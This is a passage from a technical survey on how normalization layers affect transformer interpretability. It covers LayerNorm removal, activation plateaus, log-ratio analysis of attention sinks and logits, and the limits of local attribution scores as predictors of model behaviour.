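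Kanavalau and colleagues use a penalty to keep the length of the final state near a fixed target. Their GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 130 for the earlier version. This suggests that the earlier version failed because the length of its state was poorly controlled, and that removing LayerNorm does not have to cause this failure.

### Activation plateaus

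As a state is moved further from its starting point, a model's output often barely changes, then changes abruptly. Researchers call the flat regions *activation plateaus*. A steering vector that seems to do nothing may not have moved the state across a plateau's boundary. Normalization is an obvious possible cause of plateaus, since it already makes blocks insensitive to changes in a state's length.

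An experiment on GPT-2 Large in 2025 tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The experimenters recorded the last token's state at an early layer for both prompts. They then moved from one state to the other in small steps, turning the direction gradually and changing the length evenly, and ran the rest of the model from each intermediate state. If A and B are the outputs for the two prompts and x is the output at some step, the relative distance

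d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

rises from 0 to 1 along the path. For some pairs it rose fairly steadily. For others it stayed low, jumped, and then stayed high, which means that there were two plateaus with a boundary between them. The plateaus became flatter, and the boundary sharper, with each additional layer between the change and the measurement.

To find what causes the plateaus, the experimenters fixed the output of every attention block at its average over the path. This changed the curves only slightly, but fixing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. That result alone does not rule out LayerNorm as the cause, because the LayerNorm before an MLP acts only through that MLP's output. So they repeated the basic experiment in a GPT-2 without LayerNorm and found almost the same curves, with slightly less sharp boundaries.

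The MLPs themselves were most sensitive to their input near the boundary. The sensitivities of successive layers roughly multiply, which explains why the boundary sharpens with depth.

Plateaus can therefore form without LayerNorm's division, although LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the original GPT-2. The state's norm shrinks near the boundary, and normalization enlarges changes to states with small norms, which would sharpen the jump. During fine-tuning, the MLPs could have learned to sharpen it instead.

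Nobody appears to have repeated the removal test for plateaus in an RMSNorm model, but indirect evidence suggests that the denominator is not the main cause there either. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, when they rotated an early state without changing its length. Under RMSNorm, such a rotation does not change the next denominator, though it can change later ones.

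They also found that the models were more sensitive to directions that represent a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two. When a model is equally sensitive to two such directions, their fitted curve implies that the state has to move about 5% further along an even mixture of them to leave the plateau. Random directions showed no such difference. RMSNorm's division treats all directions perpendicular to the state alike, so the difference in sensitivity must come from the model's learned weights.

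*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that stable regions sharpen as OLMo-7B trains and that randomly initialized models do not have them. This suggests that normalization without training is not enough to create stable regions, since the untrained models have the same layers.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used the same idea to choose steering strengths. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that the state landed where later layers were least sensitive to further movement. On web text, the most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain shows that the location of the plateaus carries some information about how strongly to steer.

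### Other models and RMSNorm

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2, a 2019 model, changes more than the denominators. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's state grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token also falls from 55% to 45%. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings from a LayerNorm-free model apply to the original. Assuming that they do is safest when the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model all behave alike, as they did for attribution patching.

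The 2025 preprint concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. In their slides for the April 2026 conference, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. They had started on Pythia models but ran out of time.

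*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) independently replicates the removal itself. Removing all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small, but with a different attention function and different MLP activations, raised the loss by only 0.0087. This probably understates the effect of the removal, because the process included 5,000 extra training steps that the comparison model did not get.

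Kanavalau and colleagues came closest to a replication for RMSNorm, the layer used in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, and faded out all the RMSNorms together during training instead of removing them one at a time, replacing each with a fixed scaling. Removing every RMSNorm except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%. They measured loss and speed but did not test attribution methods.

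The missing mean subtraction probably doesn't matter much, because centering cannot make writes interact. Outlier coordinates are a more serious concern. According to Qiu and colleagues, models use them to control the denominator. Replacing the denominator with a constant would remove that control, and Kanavalau and colleagues did not test models with such outliers.

Testing direct logit attribution, at least, does not require removing the normalization. An experimenter can subtract a head's output from the final state of any RMSNorm model, recompute the denominator and measure the error directly.

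## Log-ratio methods from the statistics of proportions

An experimenter can measure quantities in which the denominator cancels, instead of freezing or removing it. In the opening example, adding 5 to the first coordinate shrank the normalized values of the other two by a third, but the ratio between those two stayed the same. Statisticians have built methods on this property for data such as budgets, where only the shares of a total carry information. These methods fit attention weights and output probabilities exactly, because both sum to one, but fit the hidden states of an RMSNorm model only partly.

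### Correlations that come from the divisor

In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson warned against correlating quantities that share a divisor. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses measurements of three bones as an example. Suppose someone groups the measurements in threes at random, so that those in each group are unrelated. Dividing two of the measurements in each group by the third still gives two positively correlated ratios, with a correlation probably close to 0.5. Pearson called this "spurious correlation".

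Taking logarithms shows where the 0.5 comes from. Let A, B and C be independent measurements whose logarithms all have variance V. Then ln(A/C) = ln A − ln C has variance 2V, and so does ln(B/C). The two share only the term −ln C, so their covariance is V and their correlation is V/(2V) = 0.5.

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes a similar problem in pre-norm transformers. An attention head may need to read only one kind of information, such as a token's position, from a subspace of the state. But normalization divides all subspaces by the same denominator, so a change in one alters what the head reads from another. According to the paper, the subspaces stay independent only if the model learns a strict structure of "orthogonal spheres", in which the part of the state in each subspace has a fixed length and the denominator therefore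 never changes.

Pearson's divisor was a separate measurement. Dividing parts by their total is called *closure*, and it tends to create negative correlations because one share can rise only if others fall. For D interchangeable parts with a fixed sum, the variance of the sum is zero, so the correlation between any two parts must be −1/(D − 1). That is −0.5 for three parts but only −0.0002 for 4096. Closure therefore matters most when there are few parts or when a few parts make up most of the total. Similarly, a normalization denominator couples coordinates most strongly when a few of them make up most of the state's length.

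*Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) illustrates closure with government spending. Of the money Belgium spent on four budget items in 2019, 3.7% went to defence, 31.5% to the economy, 35.8% to health and 29.0% to education. Leaving out the economy raises health's share to 52.2% and education's to 42.4%, although neither budget changed. Spending on health is 1.23 times spending on education either way.

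### The log-ratio toolkit

A *composition* is a set of positive parts in which only the ratios between parts carry information. John Aitchison proposed in 1982, and in a 1986 book, that statisticians analyse the logarithms of these ratios. There are several standard ways to convert a composition into log-ratios.

| Log-ratio | Definition | Result for (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | logarithm of each part divided by a chosen reference part | (0.69, 0), with the third part as reference |
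| Centered | logarithm of each part divided by the geometric mean of all parts | (0.46, −0.23, −0.23) |
| Isometric | the centered log-ratios, expressed along perpendicular axes | (0.57, 0) |

Additive log-ratios are the easiest to interpret, but they treat the reference part differently from the rest. Centered log-ratios treat all parts alike and always sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. Isometric log-ratios remove that redundancy. In the example, the two isometric coordinates are √(2/3) ln(p₁/√(p₂p₃)) and √(1/2) ln(p₂/p₃). The factors √(2/3) and √(1/2) keep distances the same as for centered log-ratios.

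The *Aitchison distance* between two compositions is the straight-line distance between their centered log-ratios. Moving from (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) takes the first part from twice to eight times each of the others, a distance of √(2/3) × ln 4 = 1.13. Any change that quadruples the first part relative to each of the other two covers the same distance, even if the first part starts very small.

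Aitchison also required *subcompositional coherence*, meaning that conclusions about some of the parts should not depend on whether the analyst kept or dropped the others. Recomputing the Belgian percentages without the other parts changes the figures for health and education but not their ratio.

*Perturbation*, which replaces ordinary addition, multiplies two compositions part by part and closes the result. *Powering*, which replaces scaling, raises every part to the same power and closes the result. Perturbation adds the log-ratios of the two compositions, and powering multiplies all log-ratios by the exponent.

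### Attention weights as compositions

For each token, an attention head uses a softmax to compute a row of weights, which sum to one, over the tokens it can attend to. Adding a vector of biases to the logits is therefore a perturbation of the row, and dividing the logits by a temperature is powering. Lee (2026) shows in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* that each logit minus the mean logit of its row equals the logarithm of the weight minus the mean logarithm of the row's weights. This difference is the centered log-ratio, so researchers can compute the centered log-ratio from the logits without taking the logarithm of very small weights.

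On this scale, the first token averaged about 6.1 in one head of Llama-3.2-1B, which corresponds to a weight roughly 450 times the geometric mean of its row. Such a token is called an *attention sink*. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows how sinks distort comparisons between heads. When comparing attention rows, some researchers keep the sink, while others drop it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, often without reporting which they did.

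Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three rows, each dividing its attention among a sink and two other tokens:

| Row | Sink | First other token | Second other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| q | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| r | 90% | 2% | 8% |

Outside the sink, p and q both divide their attention 4 to 1, while r divides it 1 to 4.

| Score | p and q, sink kept | p and r, sink kept | p and q, sink dropped | p and r, sink dropped |
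|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Aitchison distance | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

When the sink is included, r is closer than q to p by both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, but q is closer by both when the sink is excluded. Aitchison distance puts q closer in both cases, but only because the sink in p and r is below about 0.96. Above that value, r would also be closer by the full Aitchison distance.

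To avoid this dependence, Papamichalis and Ruane split the distance into two parts:

(Aitchison distance)² = (content distance)² + (difference in sink balance)²

The *content distance* is the Aitchison distance computed without the sink. The *sink balance* is √((D − 1)/D) times the logarithm of the ratio of the sink's weight to the geometric mean of the other weights. The balances of p and q are 2.54 and 1.44, and the difference of 1.10 is their whole Aitchison distance. Since p and r have the same balance, their distance of 1.96 is entirely content distance.

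The entropy of a row splits in a similar way. If the sink has weight s and the other weights have entropy H(content) after closure, then

H(row) = H(sink versus the rest) + (1 − s) × H(content)

The attention row (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) has an entropy of 0.23, lower than the 0.70 of (0.50, 0.4995, 0.0005). Dropping the sink, which is the first entry, and renormalizing reverses the order, and the entropies become 0.69 and 0.008. This happens because the first row's remaining attention is split evenly, while nearly all of the second row's is on one token.

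### How much the sink changes in practice

Papamichalis and Ruane tested ten pretrained models: GPT-2, five Pythia models, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a vision transformer. From each model they drew 50,000 sets of three heads and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. Depending on the model and the score, 17 to 47% of the answers changed when they dropped the sink. If the answers with and without the sink were unrelated, 50% would change. Answers based on the content distance never change, by definition.

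They also repeated an earlier analysis that grouped the heads of BERT, an older language model, by the similarity of their attention. The groupings with and without the sink hardly agreed, scoring 0.01 to 0.05 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

Pruning shows whether a similarity score identifies heads that the model can do without. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that looked most redundant, as measured by either the content distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of difference between probability distributions) with the sink kept. The last three columns give perplexity, where lower is better.

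| Model | Mean weight on the sink | No pruning | Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | Content distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 15.3 | 2,094 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 12.1 | 310.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 14.8 | 111.5 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 104.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 20.4 | 33.4 | 377.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 131.4 | 142.1 | 721.5 |

The content distance avoided the worst damage in the Llama and Qwen models but did much worse than the standard score in GPT-2 and Pythia. Even where it helped, most of the benefit came from dropping the sink. Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink gave 70.5 in the smaller Llama and 25.3 in the larger one, so the logarithms added little and sometimes made the results worse. Choosing heads at random beat the content distance in half of the 30 combinations of model and pruning level. A rule for predicting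 which score would work was right on one of three new models, wrong on another and inconclusive on the third.

The logarithms did help in a test of temperature. Papamichalis and Ruane rescaled the content logits of all heads by the same constant, which leaves the order of each head's logits unchanged. The content-distance results stayed the same, but with Jensen–Shannon divergence and no sink, up to 38% of the heads chosen for pruning changed.

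Attention entropy often falls during training, and engineers treat a very low value as a warning of instability. Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that the fall would come from growing sinks, while the spread of the content, measured by log-ratios, stayed about the same. The prediction failed in the three smallest Pythia models, where the spread changed by 57 to 85%. The researchers then used the entropy identity to calculate how much of the fall was not due to a drop in content entropy. The share was 30% in the 70-million-parameter model, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion. These figures are exploratory and probably too low, because the identity multiplies content entropy by 1 − s, whereas the calculation counts any drop in content entropy in full.

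Log-ratios also help with long inputs. In *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* (ICML 2026), Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu ask whether a model can still tell important tokens apart when the input grows and every attention weight shrinks. Suppose one token has a logit of 2 and all others have 0. It receives 6.9% of the attention among 100 tokens and 0.07% among 10,000, but its weight is always e² ≈ 7.4 times that of any other token, so the log-ratio stays at 2. Hilton-Jones and colleagues show that under idealized conditions such relative differences do not vanish just because the input is long. Under more realistic conditions, they work out how strongly the model would have to adjust its logits to keep its choices clear. Temperature acts by powering, so halving it doubles every Aitchison distance.

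### From proportions to normalized states

If we scale a normalized state to unit length, its squared coordinates sum to one. They are the closure of the squared raw coordinates. For example, the squares of (2, 4, 4) are 4, 16 and 16, and dividing by their sum gives (1/9, 4/9, 4/9). Taking square roots gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the vector that the next block receives. The square root maps every composition to a point on the unit sphere with no negative coordinates. With this scaling, RMSNorm without its gain is therefore the same as closing the squared coordinates and taking square roots, apart from signs.

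In the example, adding 5 to the first coordinate changes the proportions to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The log-ratio between the second and third coordinates stays at zero. Between the first and second, the log-ratio of the normalized coordinates rises from ln(2/4) to ln(7/4), a change of ln 3.5 = 1.25. This is exactly the factor by which the raw first coordinate grew. (For the squared proportions, the change is twice as large.)

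If changes multiply coordinates, log-ratios also remove the interaction effect that the denominator creates. This applies, for example, when one change multiplies the first coordinate by 3.5 and another doubles the second.

| State | Second normalized coordinate | Log-ratio of second to third |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4) | 0.667 | 0 |
| (7, 4, 4) | 0.444 | 0 |
| (2, 8, 4) | 0.873 | 0.693 |
| (7, 8, 4) | 0.704 | 0.693 |

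The two changes, made separately, shift the second normalized coordinate by amounts that add up to −0.016, but making both raises it by 0.038. The log-ratio rises by ln 2 whether or not the first coordinate has changed.

RMSNorm's gain adds a constant to each log-ratio, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two coordinates' gains. As long as neither gain is zero, this constant cancels when one compares the same log-ratio in two states. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which changes the ratio of two coordinates. One can instead use the ratio of two differences, such as (x₁ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₄), which LayerNorm's centering and division leave unchanged.

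The split between sink and content also has a counterpart in log-ratio methods. Cheng and colleagues found that one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. If s is that coordinate's share of the squared length, the shrinkage factor is √(1 − s). A researcher can therefore report s separately from how the ordinary coordinates compare with one another.

No published study appears to apply log-ratio methods directly to the hidden states of RMSNorm models. Such a study would probably have trouble, for several algebraic reasons.

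### Signs, zeros and the choice of axes

Compositions have only positive parts, but hidden states also have negative coordinates. Squaring the coordinates removes their signs, so (2, 4, 4) and (2, −4, 4) have the same composition. An analysis of squared coordinates would therefore miss the sign flip, even though the flip changes the next block's input.

A coordinate that changes sign gradually must pass through zero, where its logarithm is undefined. Log-ratios also exaggerate small changes to coordinates near zero. Adding 0.1 to a coordinate of 0.01 would barely affect the next block, but it multiplies the coordinate by 11 and changes its log-ratios by 2.40, almost twice as much as the write of 5 in the example.

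Statisticians have the same difficulty with zeros in real compositions. In a review of Aitchison's 1982 article, Coenders and colleagues repeat his point that how to treat zeros depends on why they occur. Papamichalis and Ruane avoid the zeros that attention masks create by comparing only tokens visible in every row, and they replace the few remaining zeros with a millionth. But in a hidden state, a coordinate near zero is an ordinary value, not missing data. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, argue that approximate coherence is enough for practical purposes, which would permit power transformations that accept zeros, such as the square root.

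Another option is to measure angles on the sphere. Watson and Philip proposed this for compositions in 1989, which led to a published dispute with Aitchison. *Compositional random forest* (Masoumifard, van der Westhuizen and Gardner-Lubbe, 2026) recounts the dispute and compares prediction methods based on each approach. In simulations, the best method depended on how the parts varied together, and a method based on the sphere was the most accurate in two of three designs. So there is no general statistical reason to prefer logarithms.

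For hidden states, the angle has the advantage that it handles negative values and zeros and does not depend on the choice of axes. However, it lacks subcompositional coherence. In the earlier example of a state dominated by one coordinate of 1000, dropping that coordinate raises the steered state's cosine with the steering vector from 0.10 to 0.84, much as dropping an attention sink changes a comparison of heads.

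Log-ratios, by contrast, depend heavily on the axes. Attention weights have natural parts, one for each token, but a concept in a hidden state may lie along any direction. If we rotate the second and third axes of the example by 30 degrees, the state (2, 4, 4) becomes (2, 5.46, 1.46). Its length is still 6 and RMSNorm divides it by the same number, but the log-ratio of the last two coordinates changes from 0 to 1.32. An Aitchison distance between two hidden states would therefore partly measure the choice of axes.

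### Writes add where perturbation multiplies

Components and steering vectors add to the state, while perturbation multiplies its parts. Adding 5 to a coordinate of 2 multiplies it by 3.5, but adding 5 to a coordinate of 50 multiplies it by only 1.1. The same steering vector therefore changes log-ratios by different amounts from token to token.

Log-ratios can create interactions that the raw stream does not have. Suppose two components each add 5 to the first coordinate of (2, 4, 4). Either write alone changes the log-ratio of the first to the second coordinate by ln 3.5 = 1.25, so the separate effects sum to 2.51. Together they raise the coordinate from 2 to 12 and the log-ratio by ln 6 = 1.79. The interaction effect of −0.71 comes entirely from taking the logarithm of a sum. For the same reason, a log-ratio does not split into one term per write the way a logit does in direct logit attribution.

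One transformer variant avoids these problems by design. Its residual stream is always a set of proportions, its attention and feed-forward layers work on centered log-ratios, and each update is a perturbation. Aitchison's methods are therefore exact for this variant, but this gives little information about models whose blocks add ordinary vectors to the stream.

The ratio of two readings is still useful in ordinary models, and using it doesn't require treating the whole state as a composition. For two fixed directions a and b, (a·x)/(b·x) is the same before and after division by the RMSNorm denominator, so if the ratio changes, something other than the denominator must have changed. The ratio becomes unstable when b·x is close to zero, and its logarithm is defined only when the two readings have the same sign.

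### Exact log-ratios at the output

The output probabilities are a true composition. The softmax gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit and divides by the total, so the logit difference between tokens A and B is

logit(A) − logit(B) = ln(p(A)/p(B))

This is an additive log-ratio with B as the reference. The softmax total cancels, so the result does not depend on which other tokens are in the vocabulary, but the final normalization denominator still divides the difference.

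Perturbation and powering exactly describe an intervention's effect on the output probabilities. Let S and S′ be the final RMSNorm denominators before and after the intervention, and suppose the output layer has no bias. To get each new logit, add the contribution of the change in the writes, computed with the old denominator, to the old logit, then multiply the sum by S/S′. The change in the writes therefore perturbs the output probabilities, and the change in the denominator raises the result to the power S/S′, as a change of temperature would.

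If only the final denominator changes, every logit difference changes by the same factor, so the ratios between the differences stay the same. For example, if three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 0, a ratio S/S′ of 1.5 changes them to 4.5, 3 and 0. The first two logits differ from the last in the ratio 3 to 2 both before and after. An experimenter can check these ratios without access to the hidden state. If they change, the intervention has done more than rescale the output.

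### Splitting the growth of a logit difference

When an intervention changes a logit difference, one can also calculate how much of its growth or decline comes from the final denominator. Write the difference as N/S, where N is its value before division by the denominator. If the intervention changes N to N′ and S to S′, then

(N′/S′) / (N/S) = (N′/N) × (S/S′)

ln(growth) = ln(N′/N) + ln(S/S′)

The *write factor* N′/N is the growth with the final denominator frozen, and the *denominator factor* is S/S′. Suppose the second coordinate of the example is the logit difference, and a write adds 5 to the first coordinate and 2 to the second. The state changes from (2, 4, 4) to (7, 6, 4), and its length increases from 6 to 10.05.

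| Quantity | Factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 6/4 = 1.50 | +0.41 |
| Denominator | 6/10.05 = 0.60 | −0.52 |
| Logit difference | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The write raised the logit difference by half, but the model became less confident in the favoured token. The split covers only the last denominator. Changes in earlier denominators affect what later blocks write, so they count towards the write factor.

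Since S and S′ are always positive, the logarithms exist only if N and N′ have the same sign and neither is zero. If a model has biases in its final normalization or output layer, this condition applies to the logit difference after subtracting their fixed contribution. When an intervention reverses the model's preference, an additive split still works:

change in logit difference = (N′ − N)/S + (1 − S′/S) × N′/S′

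The second term is the denominator's contribution, as in the formula for self-repair. When the vector changes from (2, 4, 4) to (7, −4, 4), the write changes the second coordinate's normalized value by −12/9 and the change in the denominator adds 2/9, for a total of −10/9.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) applies the logarithmic split to 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, two layers and states of 16 coordinates. The models read shuffled groups of three tokens. One token, the parent, has a value of plus or minus, and each of the other two, its children, matches that value with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, then by Bayes' rule one plus child makes a plus parent four times as likely as a minus parent, and two plus children make it sixteen times as likely. The correct logit difference is therefore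 ln 4 after one plus child and 2 ln 4 after two.

Most of this doubling comes from the final LayerNorm, not from the attention layer, which roughly averages the two children, so the state contains the direction of the evidence but not the amount. The models represent the three variables (the parent and each child) by vectors that sum to zero once their mean is removed. The average of any two of these vectors is minus half of the third, so this part of the state shrinks when a second child arrives. This makes the whole state shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the logit difference grows.

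Mohammadpour and Franke also withheld one kind of example from training. On those examples, the models predicted the parent correctly after one child but gave too small a logit difference after two. The squared denominator fell only 67% as much as in the trained cases. They traced the gap to many small differences in how the components' writes aligned, with no single pair accounting for it.

A steering experiment supports this explanation. Adding the same vector, along the direction that represents the evidence, moved the parent's logit difference further after two children than after one. The ratio between the two effects nearly matched the ratio between the denominators, so the larger effect came mainly from the smaller denominator.

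For their summary figures, Mohammadpour and Franke average N and N/S over many sequences before taking ratios. The denominator factor is then the total growth divided by the write factor. It gives more weight to sequences with a large N, so it is not simply the ratio of two average denominators. Averaging also requires every logit difference to point towards the answer that the evidence favours, or positive and negative cases would cancel. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results, which come from models far smaller than any language model in use, do not transfer directly. The calculation needs only the final state and its denominator, so researchers could run it on a large model without extra training.

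## Local and whole-write scores tested against behaviour

An experimenter needs the whole state to separate the effect of a write from the effect of the denominator, but many common scores use much less. A *local metric* scores an intervention at one coordinate, along one direction or at one component. Examples are the amount a steering vector adds along a refusal direction and a single head's term in direct logit attribution. A *whole-write metric* uses the entire vector the intervention adds, so it also covers the part outside the target direction and the effect on the denominator. Either kind of score can fail to predict what a model will do.

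### Four writes to the same state

The table shows four writes to the state (2, 4, 4), which has length 6. Its first normalized coordinate is 0.33 before any write.

| Write | Raw change in the first coordinate | Length of the write | Next block's input | Change in the first normalized coordinate | Rotation of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | +5 | 5.0 | (0.78, 0.44, 0.44) | +0.44 | 32° |
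| (5, 10, 18) | +5 | 21.2 | (0.26, 0.52, 0.81) | −0.07 | 13° |
| (2, 4, 4) | +2 | 6.0 | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 0° |
| (4, −4, 2) | +4 | 6.0 | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | +0.37 | 45° |

The local score at the first coordinate is 5 for both (5, 0, 0) and (5, 10, 18). But writing (5, 10, 18) changes the state to (7, 14, 22), which has length 27, so the first normalized coordinate falls from 1/3 to 7/27. A positive coordinate increases after normalization only if its raw value grows by a larger factor than the length of the state. Here the length grows 4.5-fold, the first two coordinates grow 3.5-fold and the third grows 5.5-fold, so only the third increases after normalization, although the write added to all three.

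The length of a write depends on every coordinate, but it does no better. The writes (2, 4, 4) and (4, −4, 2) are both as long as the state, but the first leaves the next block's input unchanged and the second turns it by 45 degrees. The write (5, 10, 18) is more than three times as long as either, yet it turns the state by only 13 degrees because it points mostly in the same direction as the state.

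Rotation is a more useful whole-write score because it compares the states before and after the write once normalization has removed their lengths. But it is zero for the write (2, 4, 4), which doubles the state and so halves the relative size of every later write at that token. Rotation also doesn't show what content the write added. The writes (4, −4, 2) and (0, 4.24, −4.24) both turn the state by 45 degrees, but the former raises the first normalized coordinate to 0.71 and the latter lowers it to 0.24.

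One can calculate the change in the next block's input exactly. Let x be the state, w the write, and S and S′ the lengths of the state before and after the write. Then

change in the next input = w/S′ + (1/S′ − 1/S) x

The term w/S′ is the new content, and the other term is the change from rescaling the old content. For w = (5, 10, 18), the two terms at the first coordinate are 5/27 and −7/27, which sum to −2/27. For w = (2, 4, 4), they cancel at every coordinate.

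### Landed writes

A proposal called *landed writes* tries to improve on raw scores by scaling each write by the gain and the denominator that the model actually uses:

landed write at coordinate i = γᵢ wᵢ / r

The motivation is that the norm scales writes very differently at different layers. In Mistral 7B, the norm before attention enlarges a typical small write 176-fold on average at layer 2, but only 5.8-fold at layer 31.

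At any one reading point, however, this correction cannot change how the writes rank at a given coordinate. Suppose the stream there is the sum of writes w₁, w₂ and so on. Write k lands at coordinate i as (γᵢ/r) × wₖᵢ, and the factor γᵢ/r does not depend on k. If three neurons write 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the factor is 4, they land at 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Their shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%. (A negative gain would flip all the signs but keep the order of the sizes.)

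The scaling does affect comparisons between coordinates, because each coordinate has its own gain. These gains can also change the ranking along a direction that covers several coordinates, although the denominator still cancels. The scaling also affects comparisons between tokens or layers. However, the 30-fold difference in scaling between layers 2 and 31 does not make early writes 30 times as influential on the output, because the factor depends on where a block reads the stream. A write from layer 2 is still in the stream at layer 31, which scales it by 5.8, the same factor it applies to a write from layer 30.

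At the final normalization, projecting a landed write onto a token's output vector gives that token's term in direct logit attribution. Both therefore include w/S′ but leave out the rescaling of the old content. For example, the write (5, 10, 18) lands at +5/27 on the first coordinate, even though that coordinate's normalized value falls. This omission produced the 49% error in GPT-2 Small.

### A split that added up to 3.05

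Scaling by the actual denominator matters more when each block's write has a different one, as in the OLMo models.

The opening section mentioned an attribution in OLMo that came to 3.05 instead of 1. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used this attribution to try to find which components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write along the refusal direction. The calculation added up the contributions of the embedding, all attention heads and all MLPs, then divided the sum by the true value in the stream. The quality check only required a result of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a result between 0.90 and 1.10.

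Including each block's normalization corrected the total and raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.384. Reblitz-Richardson's patching results needed no correction because they came from full runs of the model.

### Static writes and net effects

A component can contribute positively to an answer and still reduce the effect of changes that favour it. Suppose a component writes 3 − 0.5s towards an answer, where s is the strength of an earlier signal for the same answer. At s = 2 it writes +2, so direct logit attribution gives it a positive score. If the signal grows by 1, the component writes 0.5 less and cancels part of the gain.

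In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) found components of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt gave two people an attribute, such as Lina being red and Niko blue, and asked about one of them. The output score was a margin that measures how strongly the logits favour the correct attribute when the two attributes differ. In a middle layer, Shu amplified a direction that represents whether the two attributes match, and calculated how fast the margin changed. Shu then repeated this while holding one component's write at its value from the unedited run. The component's *net effect* is the difference between the two rates. Its *static write* is its contribution to the margin in the unedited run.

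| Component | Static write | Rate in the full run | Rate with the component held | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MLP 28 | +0.286 | +5.2 | +10.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.2, attention 13 | −0.308 | −7.4 | −9.8 | +2.4 |

(Rates and net effects are in thousandths, averaged over 64 groups of prompts.)

MLP 28 contributes to the right answer in the unedited run but halves the effect of the edit. It is in Qwen's last block, so no later block can be responsible, and its own write must have changed in a way that lowered the margin. The two signs can differ because the static write describes the state before the edit, while the net effect describes the response to it. Using the static write to predict the response would give the wrong direction here.

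The final denominator does not explain the response either. Freezing it changed the rate from +5.2 to +6.1 in Qwen and from −7.4 to −7.7 in Llama. Shu did not freeze the earlier denominators.

Averages can hide effects as well. Attention block 23 in Qwen had a net effect of +2.3 thousandths when the relevant fact came early in the prompt and −2.3 when it came late, so its average was close to zero. In another test, Shu added the same vector at the same strength to Qwen's state in two sets of prompts. The margin rose by 3.0 thousandths in prompts where the possible answers were orange and purple, and fell by 2.2 thousandths in differently worded prompts where they were red and blue. No score calculated from the vector alone could predict both results.

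### Readout shifts and behavioural effects

Researchers often use a *lens* to decode an intermediate state into a ranking of words. The lens applies the model's output layer to that state, sometimes with an additional learned map. If an intervention raises a word in the ranking, researchers may conclude that the intervention gave the model that information. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested how well the size of such a shift predicts the model's answer.

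The main model was Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a passage and a table that matched four languages to symbols, and the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced activations at layer 39, near the end of the prompt, with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language. Each patch replaced either the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block, or the output of one attention head. If the patch transfers the language, the model should answer with the symbol that the table in its own prompt gives for the other language.

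Patching the whole stream, the attention output and the single head raised the other language's name in the lens ranking by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 powers of ten respectively, all within 12% of one another. The same patches raised the logit margin of that language's symbol over the remaining wrong answers by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, a 7.4-fold difference. Patching the whole stream changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, compared with one for the attention output and none for the single head. The readout contains some information about behaviour, but its shift correlated with the change in the margin across trials at only 0.08 to 0.27.

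The scale of a readout can change a conclusion. The difference between task conditions peaked at layer 26 on a percentile scale but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale. The percentile scale compresses differences between layers where the word already ranks near the top, because first and 25th place in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens differ by only 0.0001 on that scale.

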